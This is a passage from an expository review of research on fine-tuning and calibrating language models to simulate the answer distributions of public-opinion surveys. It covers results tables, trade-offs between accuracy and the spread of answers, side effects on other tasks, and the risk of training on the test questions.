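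Sorensen and colleagues mention two working systems that are designed to find agreement in a similar way. DeepMind trained a model to write consensus statements, which participants preferred to any single statement written by a person. Twitter's Community Notes relies on agreement between users who often disagree. Such methods have problems. A majority rule can override minorities, averaging gives extra influence to people with extreme ratings, and one juror's 0.9 may not mean the same as another's. Estimating each juror's preferences also takes a lot of data.

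### Training on survey answers

A simulator is meant to match the public, and the obvious way to improve it is to train it on survey results. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose called SubPOP, which has 3,229 Pew questions for training and 133 General Social Survey questions for testing. The researchers trained base models to reduce the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the real distribution of answers and the model's option probabilities, for each question and each of 22 American groups.

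They then tested the models on questions that were not in the training data. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the real answers of the 22 groups.

| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Even guesser | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 7B, best prompt | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained | 0.106 | 0.121 |
| Llama 3 70B, best prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Llama 3 70B, trained | 0.094 | 0.096 |
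| Sampling noise in the survey | 0.031 | 0.033 |

The abstract reports an improvement of up to 46%. The paper's published OpinionQA distances for the four models are 32% to 40% lower than with the best prompt. The gain is large by either figure, but the trained models are still about three times as far from people as sampling noise would explain.

The training also helped with groups that were not in the training data. The data included no age groups, yet the distance for Americans aged 18 to 29 fell from 0.185 to 0.096. To check that the models had not just learned how Americans answer in general, Suh and colleagues compared each group's real answers with the model's predictions for other groups. Among people, disagreement grows as the difference in education grows. The trained model reproduced this pattern, but the untrained one did not.

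More data would help, but slowly. A quarter of the training data produced 72% to 78% of the improvement. Extending this trend, the researchers estimate that one model would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used a similar method on the World Values Survey. They trained seven models on 46 countries and tested them on other countries and questions. As a control, they replaced the country in each test prompt with a random one. These are the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so higher is better:

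| Test | Untrained | Trained, random country | Trained, correct country |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |

Between 76% and 89% of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country. The model therefore learned mostly how people in general spread their answers, and only a little about specific countries. On new questions in familiar countries, the base version of the same model scored 0.749 without this training and 0.770 with it, so the training mostly restored in the tuned model a spread that the base model already had. Cao and colleagues also found that trained models still made countries too similar, and they advise against using any model to simulate survey results yet.

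### Accuracy and spread

Suh and Cao trained on whole distributions. Training on one answer at a time can make a model's answers less varied even as its accuracy improves. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* trained a 70-billion-parameter model to prefer real respondents' answers to World Values Survey questions, using profiles that described their values. On six new questions, its accuracy rose from 49.7% to 57.9%, compared with 52.6% for always giving a question's most common answer. The standard deviation of its answers fell from 64% of the human figure to 50%, and to 11% for Nigeria. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed this.

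Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, reach a more hopeful conclusion. They measure variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt are identical:

C = Σ p(k)², R = C(model)/C(people),

where p(k) is the share of option k. On the trust question, C is 0.52 for Americans. A model that always answers "careful" has a C of 1, so R is 1.92. Three of their four small models started with a typical R between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough ordinary training on individual answers from three surveys, all four were close to 1.

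They also prove that the difference in C between people and a model is never larger than √KL(people‖model), where KL uses natural logarithms. A model that closely matches the human distribution must therefore have about the right variety. But a model can have the right variety without matching the distribution. For example, a model that answers "trust" 60% of the time and "careful" 40% has an R of exactly 1 for the United States, even though it gets the majority answer wrong.

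The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they measured variation differently and used different training methods. Skobelev and colleagues compared repeated answers to one prompt, while *The Limits of Simulated Societies* mostly took a single greedy answer for each profile and compared the spread of those answers across a country. Together, the studies suggest that survey training does not have to narrow a model's answers, but that it can, especially when it rewards picking the right answer for each person.

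Training can also fix a model's default answers in place. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), fine-tuning on Pew questions had this effect. Then training the models to recognise which response fits a stated group raised steerability to 66% on political questions and 78% on religious ones, but left the defaults unchanged. A model's default position is thus partly separate from its ability to answer as other groups would, and a developer has to test both.

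### Side effects on other tasks

A model trained on a country's values might also handle other tasks in a way that suits that country. *From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training a separate version of each model on World Values Survey data for each of ten cultures, such as Korean and Arabic. The versions then classified texts from all ten cultures as offensive or not.

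The training was meant to make each version the best judge of texts from its own culture, so that the Korean version, for example, would judge Korean texts best. The researchers found no such pattern with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They divided each version's score on its own culture by the best score any version got on that culture, then averaged the ratios over cultures. The result was 0.76 for Llama and 0.92 for Qwen 2.5.

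The measure can't show that the training makes cultures alike, although Adilazuarda and colleagues read a low value as a sign of this. Ten identical versions would tie for best on every test and score a perfect 1. With Llama, training on a culture's survey answers did not make a model the best judge of that culture's texts. This fits the earlier finding of da Silva and colleagues that training on Mexican averages did not improve the picture of groups within Mexico.

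The evidence that training on survey data erodes factual knowledge is modest. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the tuned Llama model's average score fell from 45.4 to 42.8. The base model's results varied far more. It scored 35.1 without survey training, 23.0 when trained on American answers and 48.7 when trained on Bangladeshi ones. These swings look more like unstable training than a steady loss of facts. Adding short stories about social norms to the survey data raised the tuned model's MMLU score to 50.4 and its score for cultural distinctiveness to 0.89, so the narrow format of survey data may be part of the problem.

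### A claim to match human diversity

Another approach corrects a model's answers without changing the model. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) report answer distributions that "closely match human diversity". They turned real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map into short descriptions of each person's values, then had twelve models answer other survey questions as that person would. Averaged over many people, the answers were closer to national averages than those from prompts that gave a country or demographic traits. The gains were largest for countries such as Ghana.

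The answers still varied much less than people's. Abels and colleagues therefore adjusted each distribution with

q(k) ∝ p(k)^(1/T) · exp(β · k),

where p(k) is the model's probability for option k and q(k) the corrected one. The temperature T widens the spread, and β keeps the average where it was. They chose T for each question by using human answers to the other questions.

After this correction, the variance of the models' answers was much closer to the human variance. But two distributions can have the same average and variance and still differ. If people split 10/40/40/10 over four options and a model splits 15/25/55/5, both have an average of 2.5 and a variance of 0.65, yet a fifth of the model's answers would have to change to match the human distribution. The evidence therefore supports the claim well for the amount of variety, but less well for the distribution itself. The method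 also needs an existing survey of the country, so it can extend that survey to new questions but can't replace it.

### When the test becomes the target

A match on a hundred survey questions is interesting because it suggests how a model would answer thousands of others. That inference is weaker if a developer has trained the model on those hundred, since it may have learned only those answers. Keeping some questions out of training helps, but a held-back question on abortion is a weak test if the model was trained on three others on the same topic.

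Training also raises a score in whatever way is easiest, which may not be what the developer intended. Suh and colleagues tested an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on texts from different communities. It cut the error in predicting each group's most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, far worse than the 0.178 from guessing evenly among the answers.

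Even a real improvement on survey questions may not carry over to other uses. Cao and colleagues say that their models can only predict answer distributions, and that their study can't show whether the training makes a general assistant less biased. If a developer trained a chatbot on the World Values Survey and then reported a high score on it, the score would show that the training worked, but not that the chatbot's advice had changed.

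The safest test uses answers collected after training and a measure that the training did not reward. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) comes close, with a preregistered test on 22 new survey questions. Two models fine-tuned on earlier survey data predicted the amount of disagreement better than the model without fine-tuning. Their average variance was 0.09, compared with 0.06 for the model without fine-tuning and 0.10 for people. They were no better at ranking the questions by average answer, and their full distributions differed significantly from the human ones on 21 of the 22 questions for one model and all 22 for the other.
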